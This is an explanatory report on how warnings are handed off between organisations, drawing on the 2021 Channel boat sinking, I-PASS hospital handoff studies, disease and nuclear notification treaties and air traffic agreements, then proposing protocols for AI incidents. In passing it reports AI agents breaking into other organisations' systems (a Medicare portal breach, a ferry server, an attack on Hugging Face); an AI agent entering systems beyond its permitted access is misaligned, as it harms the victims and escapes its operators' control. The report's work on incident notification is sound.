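| About 21:00, 23 November | At least 33 people leave a beach near Dunkirk in an inflatable boat |
| About 00:30 | Dover telephones the French station at Gris-Nez and learns that it knows of four boats |
| 01:06 | A French operator tells Dover about the boat that later sank |
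| 01:48 | The Dover coordinator takes his first call from the boat |
| 02:27 | The coastguard broadcasts a Mayday relay |
| 03:12 to 03:33 | The people on board probably enter the water |
| 03:24 | The British cutter *Valiant* reaches the broadcast position and finds nothing |
| 06:46 | *Valiant* ends its search |
| 12:57 | The coastguard learns that a French fishing boat has found bodies |
| 15:21 | Coastguard staff close the incident in their log |

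The inquiry's survival expert, Michael Tipton, thinks that most of the people were probably still alive when *Valiant* arrived, that some lived until about sunrise, and that a few lived until the early afternoon. Nobody in Britain was looking for them for six hours that morning.

Dover started late because it knew so little. Bad weather had grounded its surveillance plane, so it depended on the "tracker", a spreadsheet of known boats that the French station, Gris-Nez, sent by email. The inquiry found that the tracker routinely came late, as it did that night. Gris-Nez knew of four boats but told Dover about them only when Dover rang to ask about a different call. When the tracker arrived, it didn't list the boat that sank. Border Force, which polices the British border, ordered the cutter *Valiant* out at 01:30. The inquiry put its departure from port at 02:22, though the accident investigators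 had put it at 02:00. With earlier notice, a cutter might have been waiting near the line.

### The French warship

At the time of the Mayday relay, the French navy's patrol ship *Flamant* was about three nautical miles from the broadcast position, or roughly 15 minutes away. *Valiant* was about 40 minutes away. The Dover coordinator could see this and issued the relay mainly in the hope that *Flamant* would respond, but it didn't. The inquiry concluded that if the ship had gone, "many more and possibly all lives would have been saved".

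The ship's crew deny receiving the broadcast, according to The Independent, but British coastguard records seem to show that they were talking to Gris-Nez on the same radio channel at the time.

At about 02:40 Gris-Nez rang Dover to say that callers from the boat were reporting people in the water, and to ask whether a rescue vessel was on its way. The coordinator replied that *Valiant* was coming and that *Flamant* was the nearest ship, but the French operator said *Flamant* was escorting another migrant boat. The coordinator asked how that boat was doing, given that Charlie was sinking. The operator said it was "not good" that the calls kept coming, asked how long *Valiant* would take, and gasped at the answer.

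In four minutes, neither of them asked the other to send the warship. The coordinator didn't know that he could ask the French coastguard to order it to the scene. The boat was by then in British waters, so he had the duty to organise the rescue, but the French coastguard controlled the ship that could have carried it out. He had tried to get around this by broadcasting to every ship in range and then giving what amounted to a strong hint.

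### The missing memorandum

Border Force carried out about 90% of small-boat rescues, although the coastguard was responsible for coordinating them. The two services had responded to small boats together since 2018 without a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of who does what. The coastguard did have one with the RNLI, the charity that runs Britain's lifeboats. The three organisations had never held a joint live exercise.

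The inquiry suggests that a memorandum could have covered difficult cases, and this was one. French information showed four boats in the same area with more people on board than *Valiant* could carry, and a lifeboat would have been better at rescuing people from a sinking boat. The coordinator held the lifeboats back because he expected a busy day ahead. A memorandum might have specified when one cutter was no longer enough and who should say so, though it wouldn't have produced more boats, and the inquiry doesn't trace any particular death to its absence. Officials were still working on the memorandum in July 2026, according to the government's interim response, the Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026).

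### The mistaken closure

Gris-Nez had described Charlie as carrying 33 people, including 13 women and eight children. *Valiant* picked up 98 people from three other boats before it returned to port. The second was under way, showed no sign of sinking and carried 31 people, all male. The coordinator decided that this boat was Charlie. He didn't write this down or tell his colleagues.

The written records instead identified Charlie as the first boat, whose passengers had told *Valiant*'s crew that they hadn't called the coastguard. So the night shift had matched Charlie with two different boats, and neither fitted. The day shift relied on the records and on what the night shift told it. At 10:08 a senior officer noted that the spreadsheet showed Charlie as resolved, with 41 people recovered, a number that matches none of the three boats. Staff formally closed the incident more than two hours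 after hearing about the bodies.

Understaffing explains much of this. Dover should have had three operational staff for search and rescue that night. The coordinator was the only fully qualified one, with two trainees under him, and he worked a 12-hour shift without a break. In his closing statement, the Cranston Inquiry's chair, Sir Ross Cranston, warned against judging such people with hindsight and called the underlying causes systemic. More staff would surely have answered more calls, but it is less clear that they would have known how to ask for *Flamant*. Overwork is also especially damaging to informal handoffs, because they depend on somebody having time to notice that something is missing.

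### Seven causes and their signs

Most of the ways informal handoffs go wrong appear in the Channel case, and the rest appear in the AI cases. A handful of failures can't show how common each cause is, but the mechanisms are fairly clear.

A sender under pressure often picks the wrong receiver, usually one it already knows. People on the boat rang the Port of Dover, which had to transfer them to the coastguard, and the line dropped during one of the transfers. The crew of the tanker *Concerto* saw what might have been a migrant boat. They had heard the Mayday relay telling ships to call Dover, but they called the French traffic service because ships in their lane report to the French side. The French told them to carry on because rescue was on the way, and the Dover coordinator never heard about the sighting. The boat they saw was probably not Charlie. After another small boat broke up and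 at least eight people died, Britain's maritime agency worked with a French migrants' charity on a process for raising distress calls, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (2024). OpenAI also picked the wrong receiver when it sent news of the Medicare breach to a public inbox.

**Taking silence as acceptance** is tempting because a sender with other work wants to believe that the receiver is dealing with the problem. In the Channel, staff misread silence from the people awaiting rescue. When calls from Charlie's phones stopped, staff probably became more confident that *Valiant* had picked the people up, since migrants often threw their phones away when rescuers arrived. The phones were probably under water. At 03:33 Dover sent one of them a WhatsApp message, which the coastguard's own phone marked as sent but never as delivered.

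**Messages lose meaning when relayed** because each person shortens them to what seems useful to the next person. At about 02:40, Dover heard that callers were reporting people in the water. At 02:49, the coordinator spoke to a rescue helicopter captain, who then took off to look for several small boats. The captain later told the inquiry that if he had known about people in the water, "that does change things". His crew flew search tracks 0.7 nautical miles apart, which is right for finding boats, but in that visibility they would have had to pass almost directly over a swimmer to see one.

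The inquiry says *Valiant*'s crew weren't told either, but this is harder to accept in full. They had heard in the Mayday relay that the boat was taking on water, and they reported approaching slowly in case they ran anyone over. Information was more clearly lost in how the boats were recorded. Each boat got a new name when it crossed the line, one French entry became two British incidents, and none of the services' three spreadsheets recorded how serious an emergency was.

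**Each side assumes that the other will act** when each has only part of what a response needs. At 02:40 Dover was responsible for responding, but Gris-Nez had the ship, *Flamant*, so each could reasonably think the other should act next. The Mayday relay didn't settle this because it went to all ships and named none. Two merchant ships offered Dover their help, but the coordinator told them to continue and keep a sharp lookout, probably in part because he still hoped *Flamant* would come. The accident investigators thought his decision was reasonable, since each merchant ship was over 200 metres long and would have had to turn into oncoming traffic in the dark.

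**Discounting of the source** had a sensible basis. Smugglers advised passengers to claim severe distress once they reached British waters, and many did, so by November 2021 coastguard staff widely believed that callers from small boats exaggerated. Almost any evidence can seem to support such a belief. *Valiant* found boats that weren't sinking, which could have meant that Charlie's callers had exaggerated or that Charlie was still missing. The coordinator had taken the 01:48 call seriously enough to broadcast a Mayday relay, but by the time *Valiant* found the second boat he no longer believed what he had heard. An AI developer's security staff could easily come to discount warnings from anxious users or a competitor in the same way.

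**Early closure** brings immediate relief, but its harms come later and often fall on someone else. Dover's staff had a good reason to merge records, because several people on one boat might ring several numbers. They eventually merged four other British incidents into Charlie alone. But staff who spend a night looking for duplicates will find it easy to see one more match, and the next shift then receives the conclusion without the doubts. The coastguard also stopped repeating the Mayday relay when *Valiant* had spotted two boats but hadn't reached either. The accident investigators considered this reasonable, but the inquiry considered it premature. The inquiry has the better argument, since nobody yet knew whether either boat was Charlie.

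**Waiting for certainty** is clearer in OpenAI's two cases. OpenAI spent 29 days checking before it wrote to Services Australia, and its threshold kept its reviewers from calling the Canadian police. A false alarm embarrasses the sender and wastes its work, while a delay mostly harms the receiver. Gris-Nez may have had a similar reason for not mentioning the four boats, but that is a guess. Waiting for certainty played little part on the British side, where the coordinator had the relay on the air 39 minutes after he picked up the telephone, largely on a gut feeling.

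People can look for signs of each cause while the handoff is still going on:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Wrong receiver | The person who answers has to find out who deals with such things |
| Silence taken as acceptance | The sender cannot name anyone who has agreed to act |
| Loss of meaning in relaying | The last person in the chain, asked to describe the problem, leaves out what makes it urgent |
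| Each side assumes the other will act | Both sides exchange facts and neither makes a request |
| Discounting of the source | Staff have an explanation for a report before they have checked it |
| Early closure | The details in the closing record don't match those in the first report |
| Waiting for certainty | The sender is still investigating something that the receiver could check faster |

In the Channel, it would have been easy to see that the search had been closed too early. Anyone who compared the 13 women and eight children being searched for with a boat that carried no women or children would have reopened the search.

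### What an acknowledgement is worth

The first report of the boat that sank went through four relays before it reached a crew who could act on it. The people on board told Gris-Nez, Gris-Nez told Dover, Dover told Border Force's command centre, and the command centre told *Valiant*. That message got through. Suppose, however, that each relay in such a chain works nine times out of ten, an invented figure. If *p* is the reliability of one relay and *n* the number of relays, the share of messages that reach the end is

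*pⁿ* = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

A third of the warnings disappear, although everyone in the chain is fairly reliable and would probably say so.

Now suppose that each receiver acknowledges the message, and that a sender who hears nothing tries once more. A relay then fails only if both attempts fail, so its reliability rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. For the whole chain this gives

(1 − (1 − *p*)²)*ⁿ* = 0.99⁴ ≈ 96%.

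This calculation assumes that failures are independent, both between relays and between the first and second attempts, and that senders always notice when no acknowledgement comes. Real failures tend to occur together. If nobody reads an inbox on Thursday, a second email to it may also go unread. If half the failures at each relay would also block the second attempt, only about 81% of messages get through. A second attempt should therefore use a different route where possible, such as a telephone call after an unanswered email.

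Repeated messages also cause confusion unless the receiver can recognise them as repeats. At 02:32 the Dover coordinator told a caller from Charlie to stop ringing, because the extra calls made it look as though more boats were in trouble. The coastguard now gives each caller a unique code and matches the codes with the boats it rescues.

Acknowledgement would have helped less with some of the other causes. The helicopter's captain received and confirmed his instructions, but they didn't include the people in the water.

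### The case for informality

People who prefer informal handoffs have a good argument, and the Channel case supports part of it. The authorities recorded 757 people crossing that same day under much the same arrangements. Investigators study the nights that go wrong, so this case can't show that written procedures work better. Hospital trials are better evidence on that question.

The most obvious advantage of informal handoffs is speed. During a telephone call about a different boat, the French operator mentioned the one that sank, before anybody had entered it in the tracker. If he had waited for the proper document, Dover would have heard later. Migrant boats carried no radios, so in October 2020 staff at Dover began using a mobile phone to which callers could send their location by WhatsApp. No existing procedure would have produced those positions. Informality therefore helps when people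 would otherwise wait until they are certain, because a quick call commits the caller to less than a signed report does.

But nobody had decided who should watch the phone. It was separate from the coastguard's main system, and staff had apparently been told in an oral briefing not to answer calls on it. People on Charlie rang it several times. Somebody answered once, for about three minutes, but nobody knows what was said. A position that arrived at 02:21 wasn't logged until 03:28. The accident investigators think this delay did no harm, since *Valiant* passed through that position anyway and found nothing. The unanswered calls at 02:57 and 03:12 may have been among the last from the boat.

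Trust is the second advantage. People who know each other can ask awkward questions and admit confusion, which ought to stop each side from assuming that the other will act. The operators at Dover and Gris-Nez spoke several times that night, and the French operator was plainly worried. That wasn't enough, because a coordinator can be on friendly terms with a colleague and still not know what he is entitled to ask for. Trust can also make silence more dangerous, since it is easier to assume that a reliable colleague is dealing with the problem. Strangers don't have this trust to draw on. The callers on the boat had no relationship with the operators, and a developer whose agent has broken into a ferry company's server probably has no relationship with anyone at the company.

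The third advantage of informal handoffs is that people can speak candidly without legal risk. A security engineer may tell a counterpart at another company much more by phone than her lawyers would let her put in writing. This helps at the start, when the receiver needs rough information quickly, but it becomes a problem at closure, when somebody else has to check what they agreed. The department that oversaw the coastguard held regular "small boats huddles" from July 2021, with no formal minutes. Staff had also prepared a paper on the risk that small-boat crossings might overwhelm the coastguard, but the minutes of the relevant oversight board record no discussion of it. The inquiry couldn't tell whether officials had talked frankly about the danger months before the sinking.

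People can also be candid on the record. British regulations make the accident investigators' report inadmissible in court proceedings that aim to assign blame or liability. The investigators could therefore publish a detailed account of what the coastguard's staff did that night without giving lawyers a document to use against the staff.

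## Do agreed protocols make handoffs safer?

The best evidence on agreed procedures comes from hospitals. Doctors hand over every patient on a ward when a shift ends, so researchers can count what goes wrong before and after a hospital changes its handoff procedure. Governments have treaties for warning each other about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. Nobody has tested those treaties in a trial, but they resemble the AI cases more closely because whoever should give the warning may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

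### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS, which a group of paediatricians began developing in 2009, has the strongest evidence of any handoff procedure. The name is an acronym for five things that two doctors should cover for each patient. The table uses an invented patient, a seven-year-old girl with pneumonia.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is stable now but could get worse tonight |
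| Patient summary | She came in yesterday, is on antibiotics and a little oxygen, and her fever is falling |
| Action list | Check her oxygen at midnight and read the blood test due at ten |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If she needs much more oxygen, repeat the X-ray and call the senior doctor |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions |

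Before I-PASS existed, doctors often covered the first three parts, though in no fixed order, and seldom did the last two. A contingency plan is useful because the outgoing doctor knows how the girl has been doing but will be asleep at 3am. The synthesis is a strong form of acknowledgement because the incoming doctor has to show what she understood, but it can't supply anything the outgoing doctor left out.

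### The 2014 study

The main test of I-PASS, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in 2014 as *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, covered 10,740 admissions at nine paediatric training programmes in the US and Canada. At each hospital, the researchers measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then measured errors again over the same months a year later. Nurses searched the wards' records for errors, and two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

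| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the time spent on each patient's handoff hardly changed. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly.

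The study had no control group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether I-PASS had started, and may have searched less hard afterwards. But unpreventable harm, which a better handoff shouldn't affect, stayed about the same. It would probably have fallen too if the nurses had searched less hard or the patients had been healthier.

Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not change significantly at three of them, and at one of those three the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0. Much of the overall fall came from the two hospitals that began with the most errors. Without those two, the rate fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1. Excluding them after seeing the results biases the comparison slightly against I-PASS, but a hospital that already makes few errors probably shouldn't expect a 23% reduction.

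The hospitals also introduced much more than a list of five elements. Junior doctors took a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session, and had a computer course to do on their own. Senior doctors watched them hand over patients and gave feedback. The program had posters and a logo, and most hospitals built the I-PASS format into their medical records software. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these parts mattered most. The five elements are the easiest part to copy, but there is no particular reason to think they produced most of the effect.

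### Larger and stricter studies

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 32 hospitals, including adult wards. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Harm that doctors blamed on bad handoffs fell by 47%.

That figure is weaker evidence than the 30% from 2014, because the junior doctors reported the harm themselves in monthly surveys. They knew their hospital had adopted I-PASS, and only 59% replied. The researchers chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for the strength of their teams, and outside doctors coached each hospital through the change. Six of the authors own part of a company that offers I-PASS training, though they designed the study before the company existed and an independent team analysed the data.

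Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In 2018 and 2019, researchers in Argentina ran a stepped-wedge trial in six children's intensive care units. The units switched to the I-PASS handoff format one after another in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Staff followed the format much better after the switch, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

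Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, used the same design in eight intensive care units in the US. Doctors felt badly prepared after 7.2% of handoffs, down from 10.2%, but patients did not leave intensive care or come off ventilators any sooner. In orthopaedic surgery, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that staff were still writing better handoffs 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly.

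Supporters of I-PASS reasonably reply that intensive care units are already very careful, so a new method has less to improve, and that staff who know a trial is coming may start handing over better before their turn. But Christopher Landrigan, one of the method's developers, claims in *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* that hospitals that implement it effectively have 30% to 50% fewer harmful errors "almost no matter what the setting". The Argentine units did change how they handed over patients, but harm to patients did not change.

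It is also uncertain how much serious harm handoffs cause. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* covers 21,136 emergency visits in Québec that ended in a hospital stay. About half involved at least one handoff between doctors. Patients who had been handed over were 11% more likely to die in hospital, but the difference was not statistically significant.

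Most of the remaining evidence is weak. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies, found that 93% of them compared results before and after a change, usually without a control group. Reviewers for AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, concluded that I-PASS "probably improves" patient outcomes. They concluded only that SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), an older protocol, "may" improve them, and both judgments seem about right.

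Protocols can also cause problems. PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) reports that protocols lead staff to pass on more information, but that handoffs can take longer and omissions can persist. According to *Patient handoff protocols*, a trade article on what appears to be the same analysis, staff sometimes pass on only what the protocol lists and leave out other information the receiver needs.

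### Warnings about disease

The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, bind almost every country. Each government must name a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. The office sends urgent messages to WHO and passes WHO's messages on to the right ministries.

National officials should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. To decide, officials use a decision instrument, a flow chart built around four questions:

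1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two of the answers are yes, the country must notify. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and any new type of human influenza, it must notify without going through the questions.

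In 2009, researchers asked the focal points to apply the instrument to ten invented events, and about three quarters of them replied. When an expert panel thought an event was notifiable, typically about 80% of the focal points agreed. When the panel thought it was not, only about half agreed, so the instrument produced many unnecessary notifications and relatively few missed ones. That is sensible for a warning system, provided that WHO can handle the extra messages. The study shows how officials judge events on paper, when an honest answer could not harm their country.

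The regulations worked less smoothly at the start of COVID-19. WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website. WHO asked China to verify it on 1 January. The regulations allow 24 hours for a reply, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. This is fast by the standards of AI incidents, but doctors in Wuhan had already been seeing unusual pneumonia cases for some time. The separate 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only when the national assessment ends, so it does little to prevent local officials from delaying reports to the capital.

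WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and many governments then did little. An independent panel led by two former heads of government called February 2020 a lost month and thought the regulations themselves were too slow and cautious. A separate review committee, convened by WHO under the regulations, put more of the blame on countries that had not followed them, and found that many focal points lacked the authority and staff to do their job. The two explanations are fairly compatible. Under the regulations, a warning reached countries around the world within weeks, but few governments acted as if it were their responsibility.

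Countries that report promptly can also suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa told WHO about the variant later named Omicron, and within two days Britain, the EU and the US had announced restrictions on travellers from southern Africa. That may discourage other governments from reporting promptly. Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 require each country to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries comply, but it cannot punish anyone.

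### Warnings about nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected their own reactor and evacuated the site. Swedish officials worked out that the radiation came from the east, but Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. They announced it that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

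At the time of the Chernobyl accident, no general treaty required the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which came into force on 27 October that year. Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of a case where experts had long understood a danger but governments agreed to regulate it only after a disaster.

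A country that has an accident must notify other countries "forthwith" if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for their safety. It can do this directly or through the IAEA. The first message covers what happened, when and where. The country then has to supply further details as it gets them:

- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
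- the amount and type of radioactive material released
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- measurements of radiation in the environment
- the measures taken or planned to protect people nearby.

The country only has to send the data "as then available", so it has no excuse to wait until it knows the cause. The IAEA must then immediately inform the treaty's members and any other country that may be affected. Each member names an authority and a point of contact, and the IAEA's contact point must be reachable at all times. The IAEA also regularly sends the contact points test messages to check whether they answer.

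Serious nuclear accidents have been so rare that there is little evidence of how well agreed protocols work in practice. After the tsunami of March 2011 damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan was in contact with the IAEA on the first day. Within days the agency's head was publicly asking for faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo to get it. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the US told its citizens to stay about 80 kilometres away. Japan had notified the agency, but other countries still didn't know enough to agree on what to do.

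In autumn 2017, more than 30 years after the convention was adopted, European countries again had to learn of a release from their own monitoring stations, which picked up radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia has denied that an accident happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even if Russia had admitted a release, it could have argued that the convention didn't apply.

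### What carries over to AI

A developer shouldn't expect a form like I-PASS to reduce harm by 30%. Hospital doctors hand over patients every day to colleagues they will see again, and either doctor can go and check the patient. A ferry company's technicians may receive only one warning about an AI agent in their lives, from a company they have no reason to trust. Training every possible receiver for such a rare event makes little sense.

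But the senders now have experience. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September 2026, enough for its staff to practise, receive feedback and improve. A national point of contact would also receive far more cases than any single agency in its country, so training its staff would be worthwhile. The hospital evidence therefore supports training these two groups better than it supports sending a standard form to strangers.

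The receiver's synthesis probably transfers best. Repeating the main points seems to help even two doctors from the same ward, who already share most of their vocabulary, and strangers share much less. If the ferry company's technicians had to write back what they thought had happened, the developer would quickly see that they had missed the program left on their server. This takes both sides a few minutes.

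The tendency to pass on only what the form lists is more dangerous with AI than with pneumonia, because hospitals have seen many thousands of pneumonia cases and know what belongs on the form. A form based on the Medicare breach would have had a field for the data an agent took, but it might not have prompted anyone to mention 18,000 posts on a German wiki.

I-PASS also assumes that the two doctors broadly agree about what is wrong with the patient. In an AI incident, each side has its own logs, and the developer's description of its agent may be mistaken or self-serving. The problem is worse between rival governments. Wilkinson and colleagues note that even allies disagree over basic facts about AI, and that private companies hold most of the data on its failures. The two treaties are a better guide than I-PASS in these cases. The nuclear convention requires a country to send the information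 it has and correct it later, a rule that would suit AI incidents. OpenAI came to a similar view after the Medicare breach.

Both treaties also cover events that are harder to hide than AI incidents often are. Radiation drifts across borders and sets off other countries' detectors, and an outbreak fills hospitals that journalists can visit. A government that hides either one will usually be found out, which gives it some reason to report early. An agent's intrusion may leave traces only in the developer's records and in the logs of a victim who isn't checking them, as with the Medicare portal. A developer could therefore break a reporting duty more easily than a government could break either treaty, unless someone outside the company can inspect its records. OpenAI sent its notices voluntarily, but by then its agents' attack on Hugging Face was public and it had good reason to expect that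 more cases would come out.

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured trial of a handoff protocol for AI incidents. The closest is a test by Gomez and colleagues, who applied their escalation criteria to ten past incidents. It tested how to classify an incident, so it couldn't show whether a message would have reached anyone in time.

A trial of whether people read and understand warnings would be quite feasible. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

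*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' rates and *p* is their average. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of ordinary notices go unread for more than a day and that a better procedure would cut this to 20%. Then *p* is 0.3, *d* is 0.2, and the trial needs about 84 notices in each group. OpenAI has already sent more than half of that total, and it could randomly assign two versions of its notice to the organisations it has yet to contact.

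Harm is much harder to study. By the same formula, detecting the fall in preventable harm that the 2014 study found, from 4.7% to 3.3%, takes about 3,100 cases in each group. The nine hospitals in that study could reach that number because together they admitted more than 10,000 children, but nobody has records of 6,000 comparable AI incidents.

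## What must a handoff protocol contain, and what can be done without one?

Air traffic control centres on either side of a border set out their handoff procedures in a letter of agreement. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, has published a template for these letters since 1997. *Common Format Letter of Agreement between ATS Units* (Cojocariu, 2019) contains the fifth edition, with notes on how to complete it (ATS stands for air traffic services). Most of the template's clauses have an equivalent for AI incidents.

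### What controllers agree in advance

The letter begins with areas of responsibility, where each centre writes down the horizontal and vertical limits of the airspace it controls. If one country has delegated part of its airspace to the other's controllers, the letter describes that part separately, along with any national rules that apply there. According to the notes, signatories should check who is legally liable in such areas, a question that went to court after the Überlingen collision. An agreement between the two states takes precedence over the letter.

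An annex on messages includes a table of which desk takes each kind of message, with its telephone extension. A controller who passes on a flight by telephone gives its call sign, transponder code, height and expected time at an agreed point. On hearing the call sign, the receiving controller answers with the aircraft's type and destination to show that they have the right flight plan. Controllers who don't sit side by side should each give their initials at the end of the call.

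Control normally passes at the boundary, and the letter lists the exceptions. If the direct lines fail, controllers can use the switchboard, the public telephone or another centre that both can reach. If these also fail, the sending centre tells the pilot to ask the next centre for permission to enter. If the next centre can't give it, the sending centre holds the aircraft in its own airspace and has the pilot ask again after at least ten minutes, as many times as necessary.

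The signatories can change the main text only by written agreement, but the heads of operations can change the annexes, and two supervisors can agree on a temporary change. Controllers may depart from the procedures in individual cases, using their own judgement. Either authority can cancel the letter after an agreed notice period. The signatories need a mandate to sign, and national authorities may have to sign too.

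The centres' rule for annexes and paragraphs that don't apply is worth copying. They keep each one in place and mark it "Not applicable", so that a reader can tell it wasn't overlooked.

### Who would sign an AI letter

Unlike neighbouring control centres, an AI developer can't know in advance whom it will have to tell. If six developers and 30 governments each wanted a separate letter with every other party, they would need 630 letters (36 × 35 / 2). A common text would need only one signature from each party, or 36 in total.

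Most victims, such as the ferry operator in the invented Chilean case, would never sign a handoff protocol. A developer's most practical partner is therefore a national point of contact, which would accept the duty of finding the server's owner and helping it respond. The developer should still write to the owner directly when it can, because going through the national contact takes longer.

Some of this work has begun. OpenAI is helping the Australian government develop recommendations for formal reporting protocols, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that includes technical exchanges on incident response.

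Wei and Heim identify seven dimensions of any system for reporting AI incidents, which are a good list of decisions to make before drafting. The last column below is a suggestion for a letter between a developer and a government.

| Dimension | Options | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Limit the harm first, then learn |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Developer to the national point of contact, and to the owner |
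| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm | Harm and probable intrusions at once; near misses in batches |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary until a law exists |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Sharing with others at risk |

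Wei and Heim find that few systems combine learning with accountability, because a company that expects a fine won't volunteer information. A letter can reduce this conflict by directing the notice to a point of contact that cannot issue fines. The developer would still send the regulator whatever reports the law requires.

A letter also needs to cover both safety and security incidents, or the two sides could argue over whether it applies. Wei and Heim define safety as protecting outsiders from an AI system and security as protecting the system from outsiders. By these definitions, the Medicare breach was a safety incident for OpenAI and a security incident for Services Australia.

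Wei and Heim's seven dimensions are for designing systems that collect reports. None of them covers acknowledgement, acceptance or who acts in the meantime, so a handoff protocol needs extra clauses for these.

### When the duty begins

The trigger determines which events start the procedure. Its breadth raises the same trade-off as in the reporting laws, but a vague trigger is probably worse than one that is too broad or too narrow. Wei and Heim describe how US car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. One denied that some problems were related to safety and later recalled cars for them. Some US states excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

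Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests that developers define incidents in advance. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", which uses specific claims and test results to argue that the model poses no serious threat. Any event that weakened one of the claims would be an incident. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help a non-specialist attack the electricity grid. If a non-specialist then got such help, the developer would have to report it, even if the grid was unharmed.

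With this method, staff on duty can compare an event with a list of claims instead of debating whether it "could plausibly" lead to harm. But the method gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that a government agency could review each case before the model's release. The proposal also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event counts as weakening a claim.

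For intrusions by agents, a simpler trigger should be enough: the developer has reason to believe its system entered someone else's without permission. OpenAI currently requires more certainty. In October 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident.

A short calculation shows how confident it should be. Suppose that a false alarm costs the receiver *c* days of work and that an early warning of a real intrusion saves *b* days of damage and repairs. If *p* is the probability that the intrusion is real, a notice is worth sending when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

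*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If a false alarm wastes three days and an early warning saves 30 (invented figures), the developer should write as soon as it thinks there is a 9% chance that the intrusion is real. If an early warning saves only three days, the threshold rises to 50%, which is still well below what people usually mean by confidence.

Failed attempts need a different rule because there may be too many to report separately. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI agents were similar, 100 harmful intrusions could come with as many as 30,000 near misses. A monthly summary could show a receiver where an agent had been trying to get in.

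### Whom to tell, and how soon

The contact clause should name an office and a substitute, with telephone numbers and hours. A contact who answers the telephone for 40 hours a week is unavailable 76% of the time, and offices in different time zones may share little of the working day. In August, a nine-to-five day in San Francisco overlaps with one in Canberra by a single hour. OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42am, which was 9.42am on the previous day in San Francisco.

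Staffing a telephone all night is expensive, but many governments already do it. Services Australia's operation centre never closes, so a letter would only have needed to include its number. A public inbox is cheaper but attracts unreliable messages. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the agency's inbox was prone to hoaxes. The two sides can reduce that problem by agreeing in the letter how a caller will prove who they are.

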